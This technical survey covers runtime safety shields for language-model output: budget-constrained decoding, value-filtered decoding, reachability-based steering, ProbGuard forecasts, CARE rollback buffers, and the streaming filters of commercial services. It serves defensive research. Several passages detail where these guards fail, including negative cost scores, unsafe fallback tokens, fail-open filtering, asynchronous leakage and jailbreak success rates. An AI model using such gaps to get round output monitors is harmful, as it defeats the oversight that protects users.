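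$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

where c_t is the new safety cost, d is the initial budget and γ is a discount factor. The experiments used d = 10 and γ = 0.999. Leaving the discount aside, three passages with costs of 4, 0 and 7 reduce the budget to 6, 6 and −1. The text is then unsafe, although no single passage cost more than 10.

This budget limits the harm within each text, whereas ν limits the share of texts that may be harmful. InferenceGuard allows no text to exceed its budget, so the limit on violations is zero and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

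"Almost surely" means with probability 1. To prove this guarantee, Ji and colleagues assign an infinite cost to any text that uses up its budget. If the decoder had any chance of writing such a text, its expected cost would be infinite, so a decoder with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that an optimal decoder with finite cost exists and that the system has found it. The program replaces infinite cost with a large number and approximates the optimum by search. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats this up to a total of 128 tokens. In one version, a learned critic with about 0.7 billion parameters predicts whether the budget will last. If no continuation looks safe, the program samples once more, avoiding the tokens it has already tried, and then continues with the best candidates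 even if they are unsafe. A fallback such as a refusal would close this gap if it fits the remaining budget.

With the critic, the share of answers within the budget rose from 29.47% to 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and from 75.89% to 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The time per answer rose from about 1 second to 71 seconds for Alpaca and 39 seconds for Beaver. Almost 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget, so the program did not achieve the theorem's guarantee. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so even the 100% figure does not count any harm that the cost model fails to detect.

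The theory also assumes that safety costs are never negative, so a text that has used up its budget can't get it back. But the average costs in the experiments were −1.01 for Alpaca and −2.94 for Beaver, so the cost model must have given some negative scores. A reassuring passage could then add to the budget and allow a harmful one later.

Ji and colleagues also found that tracking the budget alone didn't help two decoders that choose one token at a time. The budget didn't affect the choice of tokens until it ran out, and by then the decoders couldn't recover. To avoid this, a decoder needs to forecast how much of the budget the remaining tokens will use, and its safety then depends on the accuracy of that forecast. The formal guarantee in *ProSh* (2025), a related method that gives reinforcement learning agents a risk budget, likewise depends on how closely a learned critic approximates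 the true risk.

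## Filtering with a learned forecast of harm

Many streaming guards evaluate the text generated so far. *PGuard* (2026), for example, gives a response a running risk score and raises an alarm at the first token where the score crosses a threshold. A forecast instead estimates how the text will end if the model keeps generating.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how forecasting harm differs from judging the text so far. A user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The model replies that it doesn't endorse illegal activities, then adds "I can certainly provide some". Nothing harmful has appeared yet, and neither "advice" nor "tips" would be harmful as the next word, so a judge of the text so far has no reason to prefer either. Without a filter, the model wrote "advice" and went on to the planning of a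 theft, but with a forecast-based filter it wrote "tips" and went on to jewellery appraisal.

The forecast estimates the value V(u) of a prefix u, which is the chance that the base model alone would complete u in a way that a safety judge rates as safe.

### Dead ends with a probability attached

Forecasts of this kind come from dead-end analysis, a branch of reinforcement learning that looks for states from which a bad outcome is unavoidable. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes how Cao and colleagues applied the idea to language models in a method called rectification. Their β-dead-end is a soft dead end, a state from which the text will end badly with probability at least β.

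Rectification then limits how likely the decoder may be to enter such a state. If a token leads to a β-dead-end, its probability may be at most 1 − β. A token after which 70% of texts turn toxic may therefore have a probability of at most 0.3. This ceiling affects mainly the tokens that the model favours. A token with the same risk and a probability of 0.1 is already below the ceiling and stays as it is. To remove the riskiest tokens altogether, rectification uses a threshold ε and lowers the ceiling for a token v to

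$$\frac{V(uv) - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

which reaches zero when the value of the longer prefix uv falls to ε.

The original theory uses the lowest risk the agent can achieve by behaving as well as possible from now on. For text, this measure is nearly useless, because almost any prefix has some polite ending. Rectification therefore uses text generated by a language model to learn the risk under ordinary continuation. This risk is never lower than the best-case risk, so the ceilings become stricter and the original condition still holds.

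In one test, GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each toxic prompt. At least one continuation was toxic for 83.2% of the prompts without a filter, for 76.8% with a list of banned words, and for 18.5% with rectification at ε = 0.4. A different classifier from the one used in training scored the continuations, which makes the result more convincing. But the text was less fluent at high thresholds, and a threshold set too high can exclude every token.

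The result also depended on when rectification started. One prompt described an angry person opening a window. When rectification started at the first token, the person threw something out of the window. When it started after GPT-2 XL had already written most of a shouted insult, it could do little more than replace the swear word with "[bleep]".

### The value filter

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, replaces the sliding ceiling with a single cut-off c. A token passes if the prefix it creates has a value of at least c:

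$$P_c(v \mid u) = \frac{P(v \mid u)\,\mathbf{1}[V(uv) \ge c]}{Z_c(u)}$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and Z_c(u) is the total probability of the tokens that pass. This is the ordinary masking formula with a forecast in place of a rule. At each step, it gives the distribution closest to the base model's among those that avoid tokens below the cut-off. The filter leaves the ratios between the probabilities of passing tokens unchanged, whereas exact conditioning would multiply each token's probability by its value.

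The exact value of a prefix is unknown, so a small three-layer neural network estimates it from the base model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally at the latest token. To train the network, Einbinder and colleagues had the base model answer 5,000 prompts 16 or 24 times each. A judge labelled each finished response, and every prefix of the response received that label.

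The decoder redraws tokens instead of scoring the whole vocabulary:

1. It draws one token from the base model and estimates the value of the resulting prefix.
2. If the estimate is at least c, it keeps the token.
3. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that passes.
4. If all 40 fail, it keeps the candidate with the highest estimate.

A response therefore differs from what the base model would have written only if the filter rejects at least one token along the way.

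Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with exact values never makes a response less likely to end safely. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. Suppose that a prefix has a value of at least c. Its value is the average of the values of the prefixes that can follow it, weighted by the model's probabilities. The filter removes only values below c, and removing terms below an average can't lower it. The same argument shows that the filtered text will end safely with probability at least c from every prefix that the filter lets the decoder reach.

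If the values are exact, the definitions imply more than this floor. A finished text leaves nothing to forecast, so its value is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Any cut-off above zero therefore blocks the last token of every unacceptable text. As long as some token always passes, all finished texts are acceptable, even with a cut-off of 0.01. The cut-off affects only how early the filter acts.

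Acting early can keep the output closer to the base model. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the divergence from the base model was 4.21 nats with a local mask and 2.83 nats with exact conditioning. A value filter with a cut-off of 0.05 removes A immediately, because A's value is 0.01, and always produces the acceptable ending after B. The base model produces that text with probability 1/20, so the filter's divergence is log 20, or about 3.00 nats.

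### How many safe answers the filter disturbs

The filter intervenes needlessly when it rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often this happens. For a prompt whose answers are safe with probability p,

$$\Pr(\text{value falls below } c \mid \text{answer is safe}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The proof treats the odds of harm as winnings in a fair game and uses Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that such winnings ever grow large. A simple counting argument gives the same result.

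Suppose the base model writes 1,000 answers to a prompt, 900 of them safe, and the cut-off is 0.5. When an answer's value first falls below 0.5, the answer has less than an even chance of ending safely. On average, then, fewer than half of the answers that ever fall below the cut-off are safe. Since only 100 answers are harmful, at most 100 safe answers fall below it, or about 11% of the 900.

With a cut-off of 0.1, the group below it has at least nine harmful answers for each safe one, so it can contain at most 11 of the 900 safe answers, or about 1%. With a cut-off of 0.8, the group can have up to four safe answers for each harmful one, which raises the limit to 400 of 900, or 44%.

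| Share of answers that are safe | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 90% | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% | No limit | No limit |

The limit no longer constrains anything once the cut-off reaches the prompt's safety rate. The count also works for a mixture of prompts if p is the overall share of safe answers, so an operator can use the table for a whole stream of traffic.

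These figures assume exact values. For a learned estimate, Einbinder and colleagues choose the cut-off from data. They take responses that the judge has labelled safe, record the lowest estimate along each one, and set the cut-off so that at most a chosen share α of them would have triggered the filter. With 860 safe examples and α = 5%, at most 42 may trigger it. Conformal risk control, a statistical method for setting such cut-offs, guarantees that a new safe response triggers the filter with probability at most α.

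The guarantee covers only needless interventions. It holds however bad the estimator is, provided that new prompts and responses come from the same source as the calibration examples. An estimator that produced random numbers would pass the same calibration, but its interventions would be no more likely to stop harmful responses than safe ones. The gain in safety depends on better forecasts, which allow a stricter cut-off for the same α.

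### Why an exact filter never runs out of tokens

Einbinder and colleagues assume that at least one token passes at every prefix the filtered decoder can reach. If the values are exact and the prompt's value is at least the cut-off c, this follows from the definition of value. The value V(u) of a prefix u is the average of the values of the prefixes that can follow it, so if V(u) ≥ c, at least one token with positive probability leads to a prefix whose value is also at least c. The decoder takes such a token, and the same argument applies to each longer prefix until the text ends, so the decoder never enters a dead end.

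The average also shows how much probability must remain. The tokens that pass have values of at most 1, and the others have values below c. Therefore V(u) is at most Z_c(u) + (1 − Z_c(u))c, which rearranges to

$$Z_c(u) \ge \frac{V(u) - c}{1 - c}$$

At a value of 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.5, the tokens that pass have a total probability of at least 80%, so a decoder that redraws rejected tokens will find one almost immediately. This guarantee weakens near the cut-off. At a value of 0.51, the passing tokens may have a total probability of only 2%, and all 40 draws would then fail about 45% of the time, even though some tokens would pass the filter.

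A practical filter may not find a passing token in a limited number of draws, even when exact values guarantee that one exists. This is the first way it can run out of candidates.

A prompt that starts below the cut-off can cause the same failure even with no limit on draws. Suppose the base model begins its answer to a hostile request with "Sure" 80% of the time, with a value of 0.1, and otherwise with "I", as in "I can't help", with a value of 0.95. The prompt then has a value of 0.27. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter removes "Sure" and keeps "I", and the argument applies from there. But if every opening had a value of 0.27, none would pass. A model that almost never refuses is likely to have many prompts with no passing opening, and these are the prompts for which an operator most wants a filter.

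Errors in the estimate remove the protection. A prefix's true value equals the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible continuations, but a neural network's estimates may not follow this rule. The network may give a prefix 0.6 and every possible continuation 0.45. Einbinder and colleagues penalised large jumps between neighbouring estimates during training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The estimates also differed from actual frequencies, by an average of 13 to 16 percentage points on one dataset and up to 20 on another, depending on the part of the response. A final token can pass with an estimate of 0.7 even when the finished text is harmful, so the learned filter doesn't share the exact filter's perfect record.

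In all three cases, the decoder falls back on the best of its 40 candidates. It therefore always outputs a token, but that token has failed the filter's test, and the safety floor no longer applies after it. The decoder doesn't switch to a refusal or go back to an earlier prefix, so a shield that must enforce a strict rule would need a different fallback.

### Tests of the value filter

Einbinder and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B as base models, with prompts from three safety datasets: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also the judge. It labeled the value network's training data and later graded the filtered responses, so the tests can't detect harm that this judge misses. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions by hand and then agreed with its verdicts on 256 of 280 responses (91.4%). Under those instructions,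 any response containing a slur was unsafe, even if the slur was an example of language to avoid.

The next table gives results for HH-RLHF with 40 candidates. Without a filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

| Allowed share of needless interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Responses left unchanged | Responses that needed the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
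| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

At its gentlest setting, the filter changed about 17% of responses but brought no measurable gain in safety. Safe answers can account for at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so by a rough count the filter altered most of the harmful responses, and they stayed harmful. An exact filter would have made them all safe. Raising the harmless share to 93.5% requires a setting that may change up to 45% of safe answers.

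The filter can change an answer without making it worse. The drop in helpfulness also overstates how much the answers worsened, because the judge counted a refusal to help with a crime as unhelpful. But the filter can also turn a safe answer into a harmful one. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model suggested learning about the history of the name. The filter rejected a harmless word in that sentence, and the new continuation described what the weapon consists of.

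On the other two datasets, the fallback was rare even at the strictest setting, at 6.5% of responses for PKU-SafeRLHF and 7.5% for BeaverTails. The rate on HH-RLHF was 68%, probably because the network's estimates put hardly any tokens above so high a cut-off. If passing tokens had existed but been hard to find, drawing more candidates should have lowered the rate, but it was 70.0% with 10 candidates and 71.5% with 80. The judge found no more harm at the strictest setting than at α = 65%, perhaps because a token can miss a very high cut-off and still be fairly safe.

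The comparison included three other methods that use the same value estimates. ARGS adds a multiple of the value to each token's probability and takes the token with the highest total. Controlled decoding multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(λV), so a larger λ favours safe tokens more strongly. CARDS redraws tokens and accepts them with a probability that depends on how their value compares with a rising target. All three methods changed every response. The filter's answers stayed closest to the base model's on all three datasets, though on PKU-SafeRLHF the filter had no advantage in the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

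A sharp cut-off also limits the effect of some errors. If every estimate is within η of the true value, an error changes the filter's choice only when it pushes a token across the cut-off. Controlled decoding responds to every error, and its next-token distribution can shift by as much as

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\right)$$

which is 0.46 for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. The advantage disappears when many tokens have values close to the cut-off, because small errors then move many of them in or out.

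To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates at every step. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's harmless share fell from 93.5% to 87.5% when the noise was twice as large as the estimates' own variation within a response. On the other two datasets, the changes were within 3 percentage points. The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but controlled decoding ran at the weakest strength tried in the main experiments. The researchers chose that strength to match the two methods' average value. Fresh noise at each step is a mild error, since it tends to cancel out over a long text. A topic missing from the training data could make the estimates wrong in the same direction throughout a response, and this test wouldn't show the effect.

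### Regions of hidden states

Control engineers predict failure with a related tool, reachability analysis, which identifies the earlier states that lead to a given set of failure states. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies it to the hidden states of a language model.

The method assumes greedy decoding, so each prefix has exactly one future and the forecast needs no probabilities. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets gives the text up to each token an offensiveness score between 0 and 1. The safety margin is 0.5 minus this score, and the value of a state is the lowest margin the text will reach from there on. If the upcoming scores are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the margins are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, and the value is −0.2. The method counts this text as a failure even though its final score is below 0.5. States with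 a value of zero or less form the region to avoid, called the backward reachable tube.

A neural network estimates the value from the hidden state at one layer of the model. Karnik and Bansal trained one version on the lowest future margin and another only on the margin of the finished text. With Llama 2, the first version detected 98.5% of offensive responses and raised false alarms for 25% of the others. The second detected 96.0% and raised false alarms for 16%. The first version counts a temporary low point as failure, which may explain some of its extra false alarms, since the test graded only the finished text.

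False alarms matter more when offensive text is rare. On BeaverTails, about 14% of Llama 2's responses were offensive. At the first version's error rates, 1,000 of the model's responses would produce about 354 alarms, 215 of them false.

After an alarm, the method tries small random changes to the hidden state, applies the one with the highest estimated value, and lets the model continue. It doesn't remove tokens. Among prompts that had led to offensive responses, the share of responses that the first version made inoffensive ranged from 54% for Falcon-7B to 85% for Qwen2-1.5B. The classifier that defined failure was also used to grade these results. Some of the steered text made little sense but counted as a success because it was inoffensive, such as a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

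An exact reachability calculation would guarantee that a state inside the tube leads to failure and a state outside it doesn't. But failure here means a high score from a classifier of offensive language. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that this leaves out misinformation and encouragement of self-harm, among other things. The method loses even the guarantee about the score, because it replaces the exact calculation with a learned network and limits steering to small changes that may all be bad. It also assumes greedy decoding, which excludes the many possible futures of a chatbot that samples its tokens.

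Barrier functions divide the hidden states in a similar way. In control engineering, a barrier function b gives each state z a number that is zero or higher in the safe region, and a filter allows only steps that satisfy

$$b(z_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,b(z_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

If b starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. The system may approach the boundary but must slow down as it gets closer. Karnik and Bansal cite work by Miyaoka and Inoue that uses this condition to restrict a language model's next-token probabilities.

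The inequality guarantees that the system stays in the region where b isn't negative. If b is a trained network, whether that region contains only harmless text depends on the network's training examples. The condition also requires that some allowed step exists at every state. An exact value is an average over the next tokens, so at least one of them always passes. A barrier function lacks this property, so its designer has to prove separately that the filter always leaves an allowed step.

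A filter can learn a badly shaped safe region. Karnik and Bansal also tested SAP, which represents safe hidden states as a many-dimensional region with flat faces. With Llama 2, SAP flagged every offensive response, but it also flagged more than 99% of the inoffensive ones. RE-Control, which learns a value function and nudges hidden states towards higher values, detected almost no offensive responses. Karnik and Bansal had to set up both of these rival methods themselves, so the original developers might have obtained better results.

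### Forecasts from the first few tokens

A forecast can also be used just to stop a response early. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, train a separate model to estimate the risk after the first few decoding steps. The base model continues each prefix 16 times, for up to 512 tokens, and the training target is the share of continuations that a judge labels unsafe. If 4 of 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25. The target equals one minus the estimated value of the prefix.

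At each step, ProbGuard receives the base model's 50 most probable tokens with their probabilities, including those the decoder didn't pick. Huang and colleagues convert each candidate into ProbGuard's own vocabulary and average the results, weighted by probability. Because of this conversion, and because ProbGuard doesn't read the base model's hidden states, the same guard can work with models from different developers.

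After ten steps of Qwen3-8B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, ProbGuard's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0141, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best of 13 other methods had 0.1151, or about 34 points. The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the 13 were built to judge text or hidden states, not to predict this target. When Huang and colleagues trained the same guard on the same targets but showed it only the chosen tokens, the error was 0.0159. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the guard to forecast, and the extra probabilities helped a little. They helped more with Llama 3, where the error fell from 0.0286 to 0.0227.

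The targets themselves are noisy. Estimates from 16 continuations were typically off by 7 percentage points compared with estimates from 128, and 3.6% fell on the other side of the line between safe and unsafe.

ProbGuard was effective against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Without a shield, six kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B succeeded 53.8% of the time on one set of harmful requests and 37.8% on another. When ProbGuard could stop the response after ten steps, these rates fell to 0.8% and 0.7%. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%. GPT-5 graded these responses, so the result doesn't depend on the judge that labelled the training data. But all the requests were harmful, so the test doesn't show how often ProbGuard would cut off a harmless answer.

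ProbGuard only stops text, so it never needs a permitted next token, and a decoder that has written ten tokens can usually still replace them with a refusal. It offers no formal guarantee, and it forecasts the verdicts of the judge that labelled the continuations. Of the responses that human annotators had marked safe, this judge flagged 5.8% as harmful and GPT-5 flagged 41.4%. Training on GPT-5's verdicts would therefore have produced a guard that forecasts much more harm from the same prefixes.

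An earlier and unrelated monitor for AI agents is also called ProbGuard. It groups an agent's situations into a small number of states, learns from past runs how often one state follows another, and calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this ProbGuard gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead in driving simulations. Its forecasts depend heavily on how the states are defined. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) rebuilt it for other agent tasks and measured how often it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one. The results ranged from 53% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. A rival method based on the order of the agent's actions did better on every dataset, by 17.6 points on average.

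The survey suggests using such forecasts for early warnings and reserving hard blocks for violations that are both certain and severe. It found no study that compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

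## Recovering after a bad prefix has been written

A checker or forecast may flag a problem only after the decoder has written the words that cause it. If the prefix already breaks the rule or has no acceptable ending left, masking the next token no longer helps, and the shield has to stop, refuse, roll back, restart, or switch to an ending prepared in advance. Which of these will work depends largely on whether anyone has already seen the text.

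### Five ways to respond

| Response | What the decoder does | What this guarantees | Main cost | How it can loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the text where it is | No further harm from this answer | An unfinished answer | The user sends the same request again |
| Refuse | Adds a standard refusal to the prefix | The same, plus an explanation | Tokens reserved for the refusal | The refused exchange stays in the conversation and triggers another refusal |
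| Roll back | Deletes the latest tokens and rewrites them | The deleted words are gone, but the new ones need checking | A pause and repeated computation | The decoder writes the same words again |
| Restart | Deletes the whole answer and begins again | A clean prefix after the same prompt | A full answer's worth of time for each attempt | Every attempt fails on the same prompt |
| Prepared ending | Goes back to a point where a checked ending fits, then adds it | An acceptable finished text | Loss of the model's own content | It can't, because the model writes nothing new |

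In the earlier example of a tablet dose whose daily limit no longer fits, stopping or refusing leaves the dose in the answer. The other three responses can remove it only if the reader hasn't received it yet.

After a rollback, a greedy decoder will keep writing the same tokens unless something changes, so the shield has to ban the rejected token, change the prompt or switch to sampling. It also needs a limit on attempts and a final response that doesn't depend on the model, such as a prepared refusal. Accepting-path decoding avoids the problem by keeping a checked ending in reserve from the start, but it only works for rules that an automaton can check.

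### Rollback with a hidden buffer

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, apply rollback to harmful text. Their program always hides the newest b tokens from the user:

1. The base model writes into a hidden buffer of b tokens. As new tokens arrive, the oldest ones leave the buffer and appear on the user's screen.
2. After every b/2 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part, and labels the answer safe or unsafe.
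3. If the answer is unsafe, the program empties the buffer and resets the model's internal state to the point before it.
4. The program fills the buffer again, using some method that makes harmful text less likely, and the guard repeats its check. This continues for up to N attempts.

Their own method for the last step, introspection, shows the model the request and the flagged answer and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The program puts this criticism in the empty buffer, and the model continues from there. An apology in the prefix makes a refusal much more likely. The user sees the apology but never the deleted words, so the answer may change course in the middle.

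The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts from BeaverTails, with a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five attempts. Without intervention, 12.28% of responses were harmful. Quality in the table is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge. The wait is the initial 40 tokens plus 40 more for each rewrite.

| Method after a rollback | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
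|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again with the same settings | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| ARGS, guided by the guard's scores | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Insert the opening words of the apology | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Contrastive decoding lowers the scores of tokens favoured by a second model, in this case an uncensored version of Qwen. Applying it to every token still left 6.55% of responses harmful and reduced quality almost to zero. Applying it only to tokens after an alarm gave better results on both measures, because most answers never triggered an alarm and stayed unchanged.

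Hu and colleagues also tried rolling back once and then keeping contrastive decoding on for the rest of the answer, with no more checks. (A k-stabilizing hardware shield, by contrast, must return control after k steps.) With contrastive decoding at full strength, the single-rollback version reduced harmful responses further, to 3.54%, but quality fell to 45.41. At lower strengths, it was slightly less safe than repeated checking.

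A longer buffer helped more than extra attempts. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts reduced the rate of harmful responses to about 4.5% but no further. With longer buffers and one attempt per rollback, the rate fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. This is probably because a short rollback often returns to a soft dead end. If the visible text already reads "Sure, here is how to do it. First,", rewriting the next 20 tokens gives the model little chance to change direction.

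CARE doesn't guarantee safe output, because if all N attempts fail, the program continues with the answer anyway. Hu and colleagues suggest a fixed refusal as an alternative. The same guard model triggered the rollbacks and graded the finished responses, so the figures leave out any harm it can't detect.

### Why retries fail together

Resampling with the same settings removed fewer than a fifth of the harmful responses, even with five attempts. This is unsurprising because the attempts are not independent, since they share a prompt and usually the beginning of an answer.

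Zhang measured this effect in the experiments on sentence graphs, where a failure is a badly formed graph. Let π(x) be the probability that a sampled output for the input x is invalid. With k independent samples for each input, the share of inputs left without a valid output is the average of π(x)^k, and

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\pi(x)^k\bigr] \;\ge\; \bigl(\mathbb{E}_x[\pi(x)]\bigr)^k$$

When some inputs are harder than others, the average failure rate per sample isn't enough to predict how many inputs will still lack a valid output after several samples. In an extreme case, half of the inputs always fail and half never do. The average failure rate is 50%, and eight samples per input still leave half of the inputs without a valid output. If every input failed 50% of the time, independently on each sample, eight samples would leave only 0.4% without one.

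The parser's failures clustered at every level of training:

| Training graphs | Single samples that fail | Inputs where all eight fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 10.2% | 13 times as many |
| 1,256 | 33% | 2.5% | 168 times as many |
| 9,057 | 12% | 0.4% | More than 100,000 times as many |

More training made retries more useful overall, but treating samples as independent became less accurate. The correlation between two samples for the same input stayed between 0.26 and 0.28. Long sentences failed most often. With 600 training graphs, 18.9% of the longest quarter of sentences had no valid output, compared with 6.2% of the shortest quarter. The best-trained parser produced no valid output for five inputs, and the parser trained on 600 graphs had also failed on all five.

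Zhang models the failure rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. After k failures on an input, the chance that the next sample also fails is

$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + k}$$

For the parser trained on 600 graphs, the average failure rate and the correlation give α ≈ 1.49 and β ≈ 1.22. The chance of failure is then 55% for the first sample, 67% after one failure and 87% after seven, because each failure is evidence that the input is hard. The model predicts that all eight samples fail for about 11% of inputs, close to the measured 10.2%. For sixteen samples it predicts about 5%, compared with less than 0.01% if failures were independent. Zhang tested the model only up to eight samples.

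These figures come from a small parser and a rule about form. Harmful answers may cluster more strongly or less strongly, but a jailbreak that works once is likely to work on the next attempt. A shield can make a retry more useful by changing what the attempts have in common. A longer rollback changes the prefix, introspection changes the context, and a fallback can bring in a different model.

A decoder can recover without relying on a lucky sample by adding a prepared ending. One of Zhang's procedures goes back from the first rejected token to the longest prefix where a checked ending fits, and adds that ending. With 600 training graphs, this procedure scored 74.53 points, compared with 69.63 for the best of eight samples. With the full training set, the two were almost level, at 91.54 and 91.81. However, the procedure lost some content. In the development set of 1,132 sentences, the version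 trained on 600 graphs put placeholders into 133 outputs, compared with 12 for accepting-path decoding.

### How long to hold text back

Once text is on the user's screen, deleting it from the decoder's memory doesn't undo the disclosure. Rollback therefore works only inside a buffer, which is a limited version of the holding back that an edit automaton does. For a buffer of B tokens and a model that writes r tokens a second, the delay is

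$$\text{delay} = \frac{B}{r}$$

At 50 tokens a second, a 25-token buffer delays the output by half a second. The reader notices this mainly at the start, because afterwards the text arrives at its normal speed. Each rollback adds another pause while the model refills the buffer, plus the time for the checks.

With this buffer, the shield can remove a whole violation only if it detects it within the violation's first 25 tokens. Suppose harmful instructions begin at token 100. If the guard detects them at token 120, the buffer still holds all 21 harmful tokens. If it detects them only at token 140, the buffer holds tokens 116 to 140, and the user has already received the first 16 harmful tokens.

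Checking less often shortens this margin. CARE keeps a 40-token buffer and checks it every 20 tokens, so a violation that becomes recognisable just after one check goes unnoticed until the next. Complete removal is certain only if the guard can recognise the violation within its first 21 tokens. If the guard needs more tokens, complete removal depends on where the violation falls between checks.

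The length a buffer needs depends on the gap between the start of the harm and the alarm, which published detection figures don't always show. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor trained on 29,000 prompts and responses with token-level labels. After seeing, on average, the first 18% of the tokens, it achieves over 95% of the performance of detectors that read the full response. For a 500-token answer, that is 90 tokens, or 1.8 seconds at the same speed. But the 18% is measured from the start of the answer, not the start of the harm, so it doesn't show how long the buffer must be.

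A guard that forecasts harm can intervene sooner after the harm begins, or even before it, but it will also make some needless interventions. In tests reported in *Predict, Don't React*, a guard trained to forecast harm intervened on time more often and missed fewer unsafe responses than a comparable guard trained to find where harm begins.

### Streaming filters in deployed services

By default, the Azure OpenAI service holds text in a buffer, filters it and releases it in chunks, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Customers can instead choose asynchronous filtering, which shows each token immediately and checks it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the stop signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second.

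Microsoft recommends that applications using this mode redact text after it has appeared. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter's verdict covers 991 characters that the service has already sent. Redaction can remove the text from the screen, but the user may have already read it, and another program may have saved a copy.

Amazon's Bedrock service has the same two modes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that the default mode scans each chunk before release, while the asynchronous mode blocks only the chunks that follow a detection. The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information such as personal data, because masking has to happen before the text is released. For Bedrock's agents, the guardrail runs every 50 characters by default, or about 12 tokens or a quarter of a second, according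 to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Longer intervals require fewer checks but release the text in larger pieces.

Even a buffered filter can let text through unchecked if it fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response then contains an error message. A developer who needs a strict guarantee would have to make the application check for this message and withhold any response that contains it.

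Anthropic's streaming classifiers can stop a response before it starts or partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that an application keeps getting refusals if it continues the conversation without removing or rephrasing the refused turn, and that resending the refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal.

The recommended remedy is to switch models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that each model's safeguards depend on its capabilities, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one must decline. Switching helps users with legitimate requests, since harmless security work can also trigger the classifiers. A developer can list up to three fallback models. If all of them decline, the process ends and the service returns the last refusal.

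For about an hour afterwards, the service sends later turns of the conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids paying for attempts that "would predictably be declined again". According to Anthropic, the Claude apps also switch models by default when a message is flagged, and if a user turns this off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

When a response is streamed, the fallback model continues from the text the user has already received, and may have to correct that text where the user can see it. If the response is instead sent all at once, the user has not seen the partial text, so the service drops it and the fallback model starts again with a clean prefix.

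### Steering to a safe outcome

Deleting the bad prefix or refusing may not be enough for an agent that acts in the world. If an assistant stops steering a car that is heading for an obstacle, the car will hit it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a fallback that can take over and keep the agent safe.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, measures safety by a margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. A negative margin means failure. The value of a situation z is the best worst moment that any way of acting can achieve:

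$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \, \min_{t \ge 0} \, \ell(s_t)$$

Here π is a way of choosing actions and s_t is the state of the world at time t. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action with the highest estimate.

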